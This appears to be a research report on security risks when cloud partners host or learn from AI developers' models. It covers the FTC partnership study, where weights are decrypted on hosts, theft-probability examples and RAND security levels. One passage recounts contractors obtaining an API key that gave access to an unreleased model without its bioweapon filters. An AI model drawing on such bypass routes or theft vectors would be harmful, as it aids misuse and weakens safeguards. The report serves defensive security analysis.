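The licence does not by itself show that Microsoft holds copies of OpenAI's weights, but there is direct evidence that it received a copy of one early model, GPT-3. In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then the world's largest language model. *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) reported that other customers could send the model text and get answers back, but only Microsoft would have access to the underlying code. Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI,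 and Altman replied in a text message the next month, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products."

The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the message among the court exhibits. It is good evidence because Altman was trying to convince Musk that OpenAI had kept its independence, so he had no reason to exaggerate what it had handed over. Microsoft could not have run the model in its own products without the weights, so the copy almost certainly included them.

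The evidence is less direct for later models. Microsoft said in January 2025 that OpenAI's interface for developers ran on Azure, which means that weights for the models behind it were on Microsoft's machines. This does not show that Microsoft's own researchers could open the files. The joint statement of February 2026 refers to Microsoft's "license and access to intellectual property across OpenAI models and products", which suggests that Microsoft had actual access as well as a contractual right to it. But a company could also use "access" to describe running a model that it cannot inspect.

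No public exhibit or statement shows OpenAI giving Microsoft the weights of an unreleased model. The o1 dispute suggests that OpenAI held back at least some of its research. Microsoft may still have had unreleased weights on its machines, because OpenAI trained models on Azure.

A model that Microsoft's engineers can open and modify would be easier to steal than one that Azure only runs for OpenAI. Engineers who adapt a model for Copilot need access to its files, or at least to a system that can change them, which gives a thief more accounts to try to take over. State-backed hackers have broken into Microsoft's systems before. Microsoft has not said how many of its employees can access OpenAI's weights, or whether it keeps its licensed copies separate from those it stores as OpenAI's host.

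## What cloud partners learn from AI developers

The head of Microsoft's AI division complained that OpenAI had not explained how o1 worked. He was asking for know-how, which a partner can gain through meetings and shared engineers without receiving a model's weights. Companies seldom describe these exchanges in public, so the best evidence is the FTC's January 2025 staff study, which drew on the contracts and internal documents of three cloud companies and the two developers they had backed.

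### How the FTC obtained its evidence

In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The orders covered the three largest partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers at the time: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand documents and written answers for research, even if it suspects nobody of breaking the law. The companies had to supply their agreements, explain why they made them, and give the dates, subjects and participants of regular meetings between the partners. They also had to provide certain papers that senior managers had written or commissioned since January 2022.

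The companies supplied information through September 2024, so the findings describe the partnerships as they stood then. Papers that executives write for each other are better evidence of motive than press releases, and some of these must date from before the inquiry. But because the agency had to protect trade secrets, the published study blacks out parts of some quotations and, for most findings, replaces names with "at least one" or "multiple". With only three partnerships, "at least one" can mean one, two or all three, and "multiple" can mean two or three.

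### Models, methods and engineers

FTC staff found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, which includes models, training methods and source code. In certain cases, the cloud company could test this technology or sell products based on it. Only one of the three partnerships involves OpenAI, so Microsoft's broad licence alone cannot explain this finding.

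The documents also indicated that the partnerships would give cloud companies direct access to the specifications of the newest models and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them. The development methods are more valuable to a competitor than the specifications, which staff defined as descriptions and requirements for a software product. Their example was OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave.

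At least one cloud company wanted this knowledge for its own models. It regarded the partnership as a "bridge" until it had a model that could compete with its partner's. A cloud company also wrote that it might miss the chance to develop the necessary technology if it waited for its own models to mature, and that the partnership would let it "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models." In other documents, executives at a cloud company agreed that it made no sense to pay for model development twice, once at the partner and once in-house. A company that thinks this way has less immediate use for its partner's methods, though it may change its mind later.

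Some of the evidence covers hopes and concerns rather than confirmed sharing. Early in one partnership, the cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the potential collaborations. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so these insights would be among a developer's most valuable secrets. The published passage does not show whether the developer shared them. Another respondent wrote of the risk that cloud companies would end up "cloning" their partners' research. Staff did not say whether this respondent was a cloud company or a developer, and they described no case of such cloning.

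According to the study, at least one partnership provided for an exchange of employees, who could join teams at the other company, develop products with them and spend most of their working time there. One respondent described these embedded employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about intellectual property and technology. Another document recorded interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on faster inference, better fine-tuning, model training and new architectures.

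To make a model answer faster, a cloud partner's embedded engineers have to know which calculations it performs, in what order, and where the chips sit idle waiting for data. To improve fine-tuning, they need to see the training examples and the results of earlier attempts. Much of what they learn is therefore the kind of practical detail that developers leave out of their published papers.

The exchange also helps the developer. Its engineers learn how the cloud company's machines behave and get help with server failures and other problems that could interrupt a long training run. FTC staff found that developers met regularly with their cloud partners to resolve problems that were blocking their work. A developer that refused all such contact would probably train its models more slowly.

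Embedded staff can also make theft easier, because they usually need accounts on the partner's systems, and an attacker could take over those accounts. The risk depends on how many people the companies exchanged and which systems those people could access, but the study doesn't report either.

### Model outputs and sales figures

At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. This practice, called distillation, is much easier for a partner entitled to the outputs than for an outsider. The company wrote that the data could speed up its development and help it judge the value of high-quality training data. The published study does not show whether the contract allowed such training or whether the company carried out its plan.

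Another cloud company expressed interest in getting its partner's data directly. At least one developer, in turn, sought or planned to seek training data from its cloud partner's products. Cloud companies that run search engines, shops or office software have large private collections of text and data on user behaviour that a developer cannot copy from the web.

The partnerships also gave cloud companies access to developers' financial information. At least one cloud company could see how many customers used its partner's own interface, and looked at weekly revenue trends. It would not learn this from its own billing records, which cover only the sales it handles. At least one contract explicitly required the partners to exchange financial and performance information. One respondent called the developers' financial information "very sensitive."

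One cloud company described its partnership as "a multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure," and expected it to help with the design of its chips, networks and data centres. A developer's forecast of how much computing it will need, and when, also roughly indicates the size and date of its next big training run. That forecast would be of little use to criminals, but a competitor could use it to time its own launches.

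Cloud companies can gain some of this knowledge without investing. Each of the three runs a marketplace for models from many developers, including ones it has never backed, and can see which models its customers use. At least one compared use of its own models with use of others and considered the results in business decisions. The companies can now see more of this use, because the marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The partnership contracts also provided figures from the developer's own interface, embedded staff and access to methods, which an ordinary host would not expect.

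### Consultation rights and observer seats

In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could consult with the developer or advise it. At least one partnership entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff noted that the companies had used these rights to differing degrees and that some rights could affect a developer's daily work more than others.

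A routine-looking commercial term may matter more for security. At least one partnership in effect required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those on its own interface, so it could not release a new model there first. To comply, the developer would normally have to set up a working copy on the partner's cloud before launch, while the model is still secret.

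The best-known formal right was Microsoft's observer seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which it took after Sam Altman returned as chief executive (Fortune, 2024). An observer can attend meetings and usually receives the directors' papers but cannot vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its stakeholders. Earlier, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had served on both companies' boards at the same time for more than three years.

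According to filings from Google's antitrust case that became public in 2025, Google had no board seat or observer rights at Anthropic. It still became one of Anthropic's main cloud hosts. Board observers hear about strategy and finances, while engineers exchange the technical details, so a regulator that removes an observer seat leaves most of the partner's access in place.

### Objections to the study

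The FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 5–0 to let staff publish the study, but two objected to its fifth section, on the partnerships' possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism." He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. Ferguson became the agency's chairman a few days later.

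Melissa Holyoak joined Ferguson's statement and also wrote her own, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025). She credited the study with describing the partnerships in more detail than anything previously published. She dissented from the same section and suggested that future work might look at whether agreements between these companies restrict free speech.

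Both commissioners rejected the section that contains the remarks about learning the "art" and about "cloning". But those remarks are quotations from the companies' own documents, and the bridge, the embedded staff and the plan to train on a partner's outputs appear earlier, among the findings. The objection therefore weakens the staff's warnings about competition more than it weakens the evidence that cloud companies wanted to learn from their partners.

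The companies' public replies did not address that evidence. When the study began, Google told Fortune it hoped the study would expose companies less open than its own cloud business, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon declined to comment. PYMNTS's *FTC Raises Antitrust Concerns Over Big Tech's AI Partnerships* (2025) reports that after the study came out, Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Rima Alaily, defended the partnership with OpenAI as a source of investment and innovation.

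One of the five companies had already argued publicly that its investment was separate from its partner's promise to buy cloud services, because different teams made the two decisions. The documents suggested that multiple respondents saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnerships, and a developer that makes such a commitment usually puts its weights on the provider's cloud.

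The FTC's study left open how cloud companies share information between their model developers, investment divisions and cloud teams, a question the agency raised in an accompanying blog post. This is the most important security question because the answer determines whether a chip engineer's notes on a partner's next model can reach the cloud company's own model team. The FTC's interest in pursuing it is uncertain. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman, found that the Trump administration's emphasis on American leadership in AI was shifting the agency's priorities.

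### What chip designers find out

One participant in the study estimated that joint chip design had given the cloud companies more performance for their money. At least one cloud company also wanted to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

A chip designer has to choose a chip's memory capacity, number formats and speed of data exchange with other chips years before it goes on sale. The right choices depend on the models customers will run by then, so a developer that gives useful advice also reveals some of its plans. If it asks for its next model to fit on eight chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, at one byte per weight, the designer knows that the model will have fewer than 1.6 trillion weights. A request for much faster links between chips might indicate a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its work among many specialised parts and has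 to send data between them.

Most joint chip design does not require giving the designer the trained weights. A chip's speed depends mainly on the size and order of the calculations, so engineers can test it with random numbers in the same arrangement. A few tests need the real weights, such as checking whether a model still answers well when the chip stores each number less precisely, but the developer can run those itself. Joint design therefore exposes a model's architecture and the developer's plans far more than its weights.

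A developer's know-how can also reach its competitors through a cloud partner's chips. Once a chip includes a feature that one developer asked for, every other customer can use it.

### Technical terms in the later deals

Anthropic's work with Amazon is the best-documented example of joint chip design. In November 2024 Anthropic described a "deep collaboration" with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, on future generations of the Trainium chip. Anthropic's engineers were also writing kernels, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on a chip, and contributing to Neuron, Amazon's software for running models on Trainium. Amazon can see whatever Anthropic contributes to Neuron. OpenAI has since agreed to use Trainium chips, so Anthropic's work on them may also benefit its main competitor.

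Less is public about Google's work with Anthropic. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, the chips on which Google trains Gemini. The announcement included nothing about designing chips together. Google has its own model developers to advise its chip team, so it probably needs Anthropic's advice less than Amazon does. But Google's engineers could still learn something about Claude if they help Anthropic run it efficiently on TPUs.

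In November 2025 Microsoft announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia announced one of up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, and Microsoft agreed to keep Claude available in its Copilot products. Nvidia's deal involved more technical collaboration, with the two companies saying they would work together on design and engineering to make Anthropic's models run better on Nvidia's chips and to suit Nvidia's future chips to Anthropic's workloads. By then Anthropic was running its models on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, so engineers at three suppliers had reason to ask how those models worked. Because Nvidia sells to nearly every large AI developer, it has many chances to leak a customer's secrets, though also a reason to protect them.

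Amazon's 2026 investment in OpenAI came with a plan to develop customised OpenAI models for Amazon's own consumer products. Customising a model usually means training it further, which changes its weights. OpenAI could do this itself with data from Amazon, or give Amazon a tool that trains the model without showing the weights. It could also give Amazon the weight files, which would expose much more. The companies did not specify which method they would use. They also agreed to build a system together on Amazon's cloud that lets OpenAI's models remember earlier work, and this requires their engineers to cooperate closely.

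The table sets out what the companies have announced about technical access in each deal.

| Deal | Joint engineering | Partner's right to customise the model or see its files | Limits on what the partner's own model team may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | Future Trainium chips and their software | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google and Anthropic | None announced; supply of TPUs | Not stated | Not stated |
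| Nvidia and Anthropic | Tuning models to chips, and future chips to models | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | None announced; Azure computing and use of Claude in Copilot | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon and OpenAI | A shared system for running OpenAI's models with memory | Customised models for Amazon's products; method not stated | Not stated |

The contracts may well contain limits that the announcements leave out. Companies that exchange trade secrets normally sign confidentiality agreements, and a well-advised developer would ask for a ban on passing its methods to teams that build competing models. Outsiders cannot check how strict such a ban is or whether the partner audits compliance.

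Anthropic's stock-market filing has made the financial terms much easier to study. Rijo listed its 33 exhibits, which include five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease, two office leases and several pay plans. His list contains no contract on technical collaboration. In the agreements it did file, Anthropic blacked out the amounts of computing capacity required for Amazon to release money, along with the prices. US rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and that is not material to investors. Investors can read the interest rate on Anthropic's chip notes to two decimal places, but they cannot learn from these exhibits whether an Amazon engineer who works on Trainium may discuss Claude's architecture with the team that builds Amazon's own models.

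## Hosting model weights and the risk of theft

An engineer can leave a meeting knowing a training method, but a thief has to copy a model's weights from a machine that holds them. Many of those machines belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The argument that each additional host makes theft more likely and more harmful has four premises: the host has a usable copy of the weights, the risk of theft from the host adds to the risk of theft from the developer instead of replacing it, a capable thief could get into the host's systems, and the stolen model would be better than those anyone can download.

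### How weights reach a host's machines

A developer that sells a model through a cloud company normally encrypts the weights before delivering them. When a server starts, it fetches the encrypted files and the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its AI chips, where they stay for as long as the server answers requests. A popular model runs on many servers, so many decrypted copies exist at once.

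In Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), each model developer has a separate "deployment account" that it cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Bedrock's service team owns these accounts, according to *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture*, a post on an AWS community site. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines. Amazon therefore holds the accounts, and its machines decrypt the weights.

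Amazon has also restricted its own staff's access to Mantle, the newer of Bedrock's two systems for running models. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, by Mantle's lead engineer, explains that AWS left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a server. Mantle accepts only signed software updates, and the services that handle weights also rely on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware showing which software it is running. AWS designed these measures to protect customers' prompts and the model's answers, but preventing logins also protects the weights.

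*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* applies AWS's phrase "zero operator access" to Bedrock as a whole, but AWS's detailed account of the design covers Mantle, one of Bedrock's two systems. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, run only on the other system, so the models a thief would most want may be protected differently.

Google sells Claude through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Customers can choose a version that Google manages, described in Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, or one that Anthropic manages. Both run on Google's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. Google Cloud's guide to partner models covers access to customers' prompts, but not where the servers decrypt the weights or which employees can access the weights.

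According to Microsoft's privacy documentation for Foundry, its AI platform, Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, with no connection to OpenAI's services. Claude on Foundry, by contrast, is operated by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Azure machines, but Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure, which may include machines it rents from other companies. Microsoft's customers can therefore use Mythos through Foundry without Microsoft receiving a copy of the weights for that service.

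| Service | Who operates the model | Whose machines | What the companies disclose about staff access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's | Anthropic's staff have none; on Mantle, Amazon's staff cannot log in |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google's | Nothing specific to weights |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google's | Nothing specific to weights |
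| OpenAI models on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft's | OpenAI has none; Microsoft describes controls on reading prompts |
| Claude on Foundry, Azure option | Anthropic | Microsoft's | Nothing specific to weights |
| Claude on Foundry, Anthropic option | Anthropic | Anthropic's own or rented | Nothing specific to weights |

Amazon also sells a version that Anthropic operates. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, this service runs on AWS machines, but Anthropic may process requests elsewhere for customers who set up their workspaces before 18 September 2026. One cloud can therefore hold copies of the same model under two different operators.

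It is harder to tell how many places hold a copy. Customers can call Claude through Mantle from 27 AWS regions, but in most of them Amazon may send the request to another region for processing. In seven, including Tokyo, Ireland and Northern Virginia, Amazon can process the request locally, so each of the seven must hold the weights of at least one Claude model. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, inferred from such lists that Claude's weights sat in a large number of ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. The lists overstate the number of places, and a cloud can sell access to a model without holding its weights, as Foundry does with its Anthropic-run option. But even seven regions are a lot to guard, because a region usually contains several data centres.

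### Whether the host's copy is usable

A company that serves a model to customers without the developer's help must have the weights, the code to run them and the hardware. Amazon has all three for Claude on Bedrock, Google has them for the version of Claude it manages, and Microsoft has them for OpenAI's models. These companies therefore have access to the weights, but not every employee does. A technician who replaces a broken disk gets an encrypted file, and an engineer who can restart a server may be unable to read its memory.

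The premise is weaker where Anthropic runs the model on somebody else's machines. The host has the buildings and hardware but may not have the keys or a working copy of Anthropic's software. To steal the weights, somebody at the host would have to read them from a running server or change the system that sets up new servers.

Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks a competent team at the host could steal the weights without much difficulty if a senior executive there ordered it. The team would have unlimited physical access, and the developer would rely on the host's own logs to detect the theft. Anthropic's deputy head of security, Jason Clinton, replied that the company extends its security standard for dangerous models to every cloud where it deploys them, but he could not discuss specific partnerships. Confidential computing, which keeps data isolated even from the machine's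 operator, would make such an attack much harder.

Habryka guessed there was a 6% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would think an attempted theft worth the risk within a year. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, doubted that the companies have teams for stealing from partners or that executives would approve it at the current level of AI. Habryka's guess covers attempts, which could fail, and it looks high for companies that would risk the trust of every other cloud customer and, for Amazon and Google, a stake in Anthropic worth well over $100 billion.

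Model weights have leaked after developers shared them with outsiders. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online without permission. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Both leaks came from people who could open the files, so they resemble the risk from a licensee's engineers more than the risk from a data-centre technician.

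### Whether each host adds to the risk

In a hypothetical example, a developer that keeps its weights on its own machines has a 2% chance of having them stolen in any year. It then places copies with two cloud companies, each with a 1% annual chance of theft. If the three risks are independent, the chance of no theft in a year is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 96.05%, so the chance of at least one is about 3.95%. This is slightly less than the 4% total from adding the three risks, because more than one theft can happen in the same year.

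That calculation leaves out any benefit of hosting to the developer's own security. A developer that moves its models to professional hosts has fewer buildings and servers to guard. If this halves its own risk to 1%, the total falls to 2.97%, which is still about 50% higher than the original 2%.

With only one host, halving the developer's own risk would have brought the total to 1.99%, almost the same as the original 2%. With two hosts, the developer's own risk would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01% to keep the total at 2%. In this example, professional hosting can plausibly offset the risk it adds if there is one host, but hardly if there are two.

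| Invented scenario | Developer's own risk | Risk at each host | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside host | 2% | None | 2.00% |
| One host, developer's risk halved | 1% | 1% | 1.99% |
| Two independent hosts, developer's risk unchanged | 2% | 1% | 3.95% |
| Two independent hosts, developer's risk halved | 1% | 1% | 2.97% |
| Two hosts that always fail together, developer's risk unchanged | 2% | 1% | 2.98% |

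Small yearly risks also build up. At 2% a year, the chance of a theft within five years is about 10%, and at 3.95% it is about 18%.

Hosting can replace a developer's badly guarded buildings and out-of-date server software, but it does little to prevent theft by a researcher who can download the weights at work, because developers need working copies for research even when a cloud company serves their customers. A young developer that tried to run its own data centres might start with a risk much higher than 2%, and using two good hosts could then make it safer.

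The example also assumes that the risks are independent, which they rarely are. Two hosts may run the same open-source program, buy chips with the same faulty built-in software or give the same contractor access. The developer may also send both hosts the same flawed software. If every successful attack on one host also worked on the other, the second host would add no risk, and the total would be 2.98% instead of 3.95%. If every successful attack on a host also worked on the developer, the total would stay at 2%.

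Shared weaknesses look helpful here only because the example holds each host's risk at 1%. In practice, attackers look harder for a flaw that works in many places, which raises every host's risk. Moving to a second host also gives no protection against a flaw that both have. A new data centre at an existing host probably adds less risk than one at a new company, because it depends on the same staff and login systems as the host's other data centres.

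Several developers can also depend on one host. Google Cloud offers Claude alongside OpenAI's GPT models, xAI's Grok and Meta's Muse, and Bedrock serves both Claude and OpenAI's models. Suppose four developers each used a separate host with an independent 1% yearly risk of theft. The chance that at least one of them lost its weights would be 3.9%, and the chance that all four did would be one in a hundred million. If all four used the same host, and a thief who got in could take everything, the chance of at least one loss would fall to 1%, but the chance that all four lost their weights would rise to 1%.

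Separate deployment accounts are meant to stop a thief who gains access to one developer's weights from reaching the others'. They help if the thief steals the password to one account, but not if the thief controls the system that creates and manages all the accounts.

### How well the hosts defend themselves

The big cloud companies can build defences that few developers could. They design some of their own server hardware, employ large security teams and see attacks on millions of customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says its Nitro system, the hardware and software underneath its rented servers, gives its staff no way into a customer's machine. AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the design. It has also written the controls into its service terms, so violating them would be a breach of contract.

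A review of a design does not show that every server follows it. People at the cloud company also write the software, approve the updates and hold the signing keys. If nobody can log in to a server, a thief has to compromise somebody who can change what the server runs. Fewer people can make those changes, and a company can require two of them to agree, but a thief could still steal the weights this way.

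Microsoft's record shows that a determined intelligence service can break into the company's systems. In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. It got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The group had obtained a signing key, created by Microsoft in 2016, that let it forge the digital passes that show a user has logged in. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work on government accounts too.

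The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021 after an outage, without building an automatic replacement system. Nearly a year after the intrusion, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. The board found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, so the failure is weaker evidence about security at Amazon and Google. Microsoft has since moved its signing keys into dedicated hardware that replaces them automatically.

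The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using detailed logs it had paid extra for. A developer whose model runs in a host's account may not be able to detect an intrusion this way. Microsoft tells its customers that the companies whose models it hosts, even a close partner such as OpenAI, cannot reach the machines that run them. This protects customers' conversations from OpenAI, but it also prevents OpenAI from watching those machines for signs of theft. Anthropic is in the same position on Bedrock. Unless the host shares its security logs, as the companies may have privately agreed, the developer has to rely on the host to notice a theft.

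In November 2023 Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service, guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that had no second login check, and used the account to reach the email of senior executives and security staff. Microsoft noticed in January 2024. In March it reported that the group had used what it found to get into some source code and internal systems, but that Microsoft had found no evidence that the hackers reached the systems it hosts for customers. The case is therefore better evidence about the risk to research secrets than about the risk to weights. An executive's inbox may well contain a partner's plans or a description of its next model, but it would not contain a two-terabyte file of model weights.

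The SharePoint attacks of July 2025 partly support the case for hosting model weights with a cloud provider. Hackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to China, broke into hundreds of servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, through a flaw that the company's first patch had not fully fixed. But those servers belonged to customers who ran the software themselves, and the version in Microsoft's cloud was unaffected. A developer that runs its own servers may likewise have to wait for a patch and then install it everywhere.

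Amazon and Google have had fewer publicly known failures of this kind, though either could have had thefts that nobody noticed. In 2019 a former Amazon employee stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One, which kept its records on AWS. The thief exploited a mistake in how the bank had set up its systems and did not have to breach Amazon's own defences. Hackers in China stole intellectual property from Google in 2009, and the company rebuilt its internal security afterwards.

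Most criminals would probably fail to steal weights from a well-run cloud, but a leading intelligence service might succeed after years of trying. The research organisation RAND bases its security levels on this difference between attackers. The third premise is therefore plausible for a few governments but weak for nearly everyone else. No theft of a leading model's weights from a cloud host is publicly known.

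### Break-ins through Anthropic's vendors in 2026

Outsiders gained access to one of Anthropic's most sensitive models in 2026, though not through a cloud host. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release because it could attack computer systems (The Next Web, 2026). The same day, a handful of people in a private Discord chat started using it. One of them worked for a contractor, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg.

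The group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. Tom's Hardware traced this knowledge to a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Mercor's attackers had got in through LiteLLM, a third-party open-source tool, so a weakness in that tool helped outsiders reach a restricted Anthropic model. The hackers allegedly took about four terabytes from Mercor, as much data as two copies of a trillion-weight model, which suggests that the size of model weights would not stop thieves who had already gained access.

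A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group's members used Mythos regularly but not for hacking (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's systems.

Anthropic gave more detail in a risk report that August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program use the models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had taken weights or customer data. This is probably the same incident, since the two weeks match the time between Mythos's announcement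 and Bloomberg's story.

The same report disclosed a wider gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate its models' answers. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, often badly. Anthropic later searched the 133 million exchanges and found no clear misuse. But for somebody who wanted unfiltered help from Claude during those months, applying for a job at a vendor would have been far easier than breaking into Amazon.

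The people who used Mythos without permission got roughly the access that the vendor already had. The vendor, a data-labelling company, could send requests to the model, so its contractors could too. A thief who got in through a supplier of office software would probably find office records. Neither kind of vendor needs access to the weights, and that separation limited the damage in 2026. It would not help if a thief got in through a cloud host, which needs the weights to run the model.

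Anthropic learned of the contractors' access from an outside tip, much as Microsoft learned of the Exchange Online intrusion from a customer. Anthropic could then revoke the contractors' access, but it could not have stopped someone with a copy of the weights from using them.

### What a stolen model adds to the open ones

A stolen model adds little to the danger if an equally capable one is free to download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in late 2026 they are some months behind the strongest closed models. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months across a range of benchmarks. The lag can be larger for particular skills, including the ones that make a model dangerous.

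The lag between closed and open models limits how long a stolen model gives its thief an advantage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that open models match a closed model six months after its release and that a thief needs one month to get a stolen copy running. A thief who takes the weights on the day of release has a five-month advantage, and one who takes them four months later has a one-month advantage. But a thief who takes them four months before release could use the model for nine months before anything similar is free to download.

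A host that trains models is a better target for theft than one that only serves finished ones, because unfinished and unreleased weights pass through its machines. Some of those models never go on sale. In its August report, Anthropic mentioned an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release, but did not disclose where the model runs.

The value of stolen weights depends on who steals them. A criminal gang with a few rented servers might struggle to run a very large model, and could do much of its work with an open one. China's government already has access to the developers of the best open models, so a stolen copy of Claude would advance its AI capabilities by months, and the research methods behind the model might be worth more to it than the weights. A government with good hackers but no leading AI developer would gain the most from the weights.

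A few months can matter a great deal in computer security. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing alongside Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before similarly capable models became common, and the project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Someone who stole Mythos Preview's weights at the start could have looked for the same flaws before they were fixed.

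## What weight-security frameworks require of partners

Companies usually plan how to protect model weights based on which attackers they hope to stop. The common scale for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. A developer that puts its weights on Amazon's or Microsoft's machines gets the full benefit of such a plan only if those machines have the same protection.

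### The five levels

RAND ranks defences from SL1 to SL5 by the size of attack they could probably defeat. RAND's later report on protecting research secrets, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same five sizes.

| Level | Attack the defences should defeat | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
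| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but more access | Criminal gang, industrial spy, disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | 1,000 experts years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

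The most capable states can each mount more than 100 SL4-scale operations a year, so a model that interests them needs better protection than SL3. They rarely mount SL5-scale operations.

To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts scored how feasible each one was for each size of attacker, and RAND generally assigned the countermeasure to the lowest level at which the attack became feasible. The requirements therefore rest on expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

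A few of the 38 attacks go through partners. A thief can break into a supplier that has access to the developer's information, or steal an extra, less protected copy of the weights. RAND also describes "organizational leverage attacks", in which an adversary gains influence over a developer through an innocent-looking investment and then uses that influence to obtain access. For example, the investor might promote a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. Amazon is not the kind of hostile investor RAND had in mind, but its staged financing of Anthropic can also bring more weights onto Amazon's machines.

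### What the levels mean for a host

At the lower security levels, RAND's framework treats a cloud company mainly as an aid to security. A developer that stores its weights in a standard cloud provider's data centres automatically meets the SL2 requirement for guarded buildings. SL2 also requires the developer to review its suppliers' security, but it does not cover insiders, who are one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

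SL3 is much more demanding. The developer keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make their own copies. If it uses a cloud, it needs machines that no other organisation shares and a network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US government work. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must match the developer's security.

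Claude runs in at least seven ordinary AWS regions, which fits poorly with these requirements. Amazon may reserve the servers for Anthropic's models, which would satisfy the rule on shared machines, but the regions serve all kinds of customers.

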